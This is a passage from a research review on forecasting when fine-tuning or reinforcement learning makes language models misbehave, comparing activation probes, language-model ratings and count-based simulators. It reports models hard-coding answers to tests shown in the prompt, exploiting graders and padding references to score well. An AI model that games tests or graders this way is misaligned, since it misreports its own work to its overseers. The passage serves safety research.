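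Other activation methods trace a trained model's behavior back to its causes. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) takes a model's answers to a prompt from before and after training, runs both through the original model, and uses the difference in activations to look for the training examples that caused the change. This could help explain why hacking spread, but it cannot forecast the spread because it needs answers from the trained model.

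Good forecasts are also possible without activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. To forecast these increases, a language model reads each dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already chose the bad answer. On new datasets and five stronger models, this method had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that made a forecast directly.

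The target model's existing rate of misbehaviour alone had an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. This may be because a model that already misbehaves often has less room to get worse. The result supports the view that a model's current rate can be a poor predictor of the effect of training. Chen and colleagues could not run activation methods on many of their proprietary target models, so they do not show whether activations would have improved the forecast. They also measured reward hacking with multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing whether a model exploits a grader in code. In one question, a student plans to judge the help they receive by the number of relevant references, and the bad answer is to add references whether or not they are relevant.

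Deng and colleagues' simulator is already a strong count-based method for forecasting hacking in reinforcement learning. It models the spread from one problem to another that the gradient formula describes. Training the target model five times and using those runs to predict when hacking would take over in five more gave an error of 23.5%, because real runs vary so much that five give only a rough idea of the typical result. The simulator's median error was less than half that. It also helped the team choose orderings of the problems that, on average, nearly doubled the time before hacking took over.

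In one case in their data, the prompt displayed some of the tests. Wrong solutions that happened to pass those tests were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. A forecast based only on the starting counts would have picked the wrong behaviour.

A developer can always answer the question directly by training a copy of the model and sampling from it. In that sense, activations save compute here too, but the alternative requires an entire training run and may produce the model the developer wanted to avoid. No published work seems to compare an activation forecast with a count-based forecast on the same reinforcement learning runs.

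### What a fair test would need

A fair test has to count everything each method uses toward its budget, including rollouts, judge labels, helper models and the training of any probe or altered model. Otherwise a tool can look informative because it had more samples, which may have happened with some of the sampling tools in AuditBench.

Researchers should also hold out whole types of exploit when they train the probe and choose its layers and thresholds. If they hold out only some problems, the probe could succeed by recognising familiar exploits. They should also run the comparison with text features from a separate encoder in place of the activations. In HACKTRACE, simple features of the files had almost the same AUC as the best activation-only probe, so a high AUC alone does not show that a probe used information unavailable from the text.

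The most direct measure of added information is whether a probe improves a sampling estimate that is already good. Researchers could fit

log(true rate) = a + b × log(sampling estimate) + c × probe score

on some exploit types and compare its errors on other types with those of the same formula without the probe score. A probe that only repeats what the sampling estimate shows will not reduce the errors, however well it performs alone. The sampling estimate would need a small adjustment when it is zero, and the researchers should choose that adjustment in advance.

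Suppose two exploits have true rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. A sample of 10,000 rollouts will probably contain neither, so plain sampling gives both the same estimate. If the probe reliably ranks the first above the second on exploit types absent from its training data, it adds information that plain sampling doesn't provide with that many rollouts. Importance sampling or extrapolation from an altered model might also rank them correctly, so the test has to compare the probe with the best sampling method available.

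The reference rates would take the most compute to measure. Measuring one rate of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% takes about a million plain rollouts, so 20 combinations of model and exploit would take about 20 million. Deng and colleagues collected a similar number with small models, which suggests that such a test is feasible with models of that size.

Their 325 training runs could also support a first test of forecasting that takes fewer resources. Researchers could check whether similarity between two problems, measured from the original model's activations or gradients, predicts how strongly hacking on one spreads to the other. They could then add that similarity to the simulator and test whether the simulator reaches the same accuracy with fewer earlier runs.
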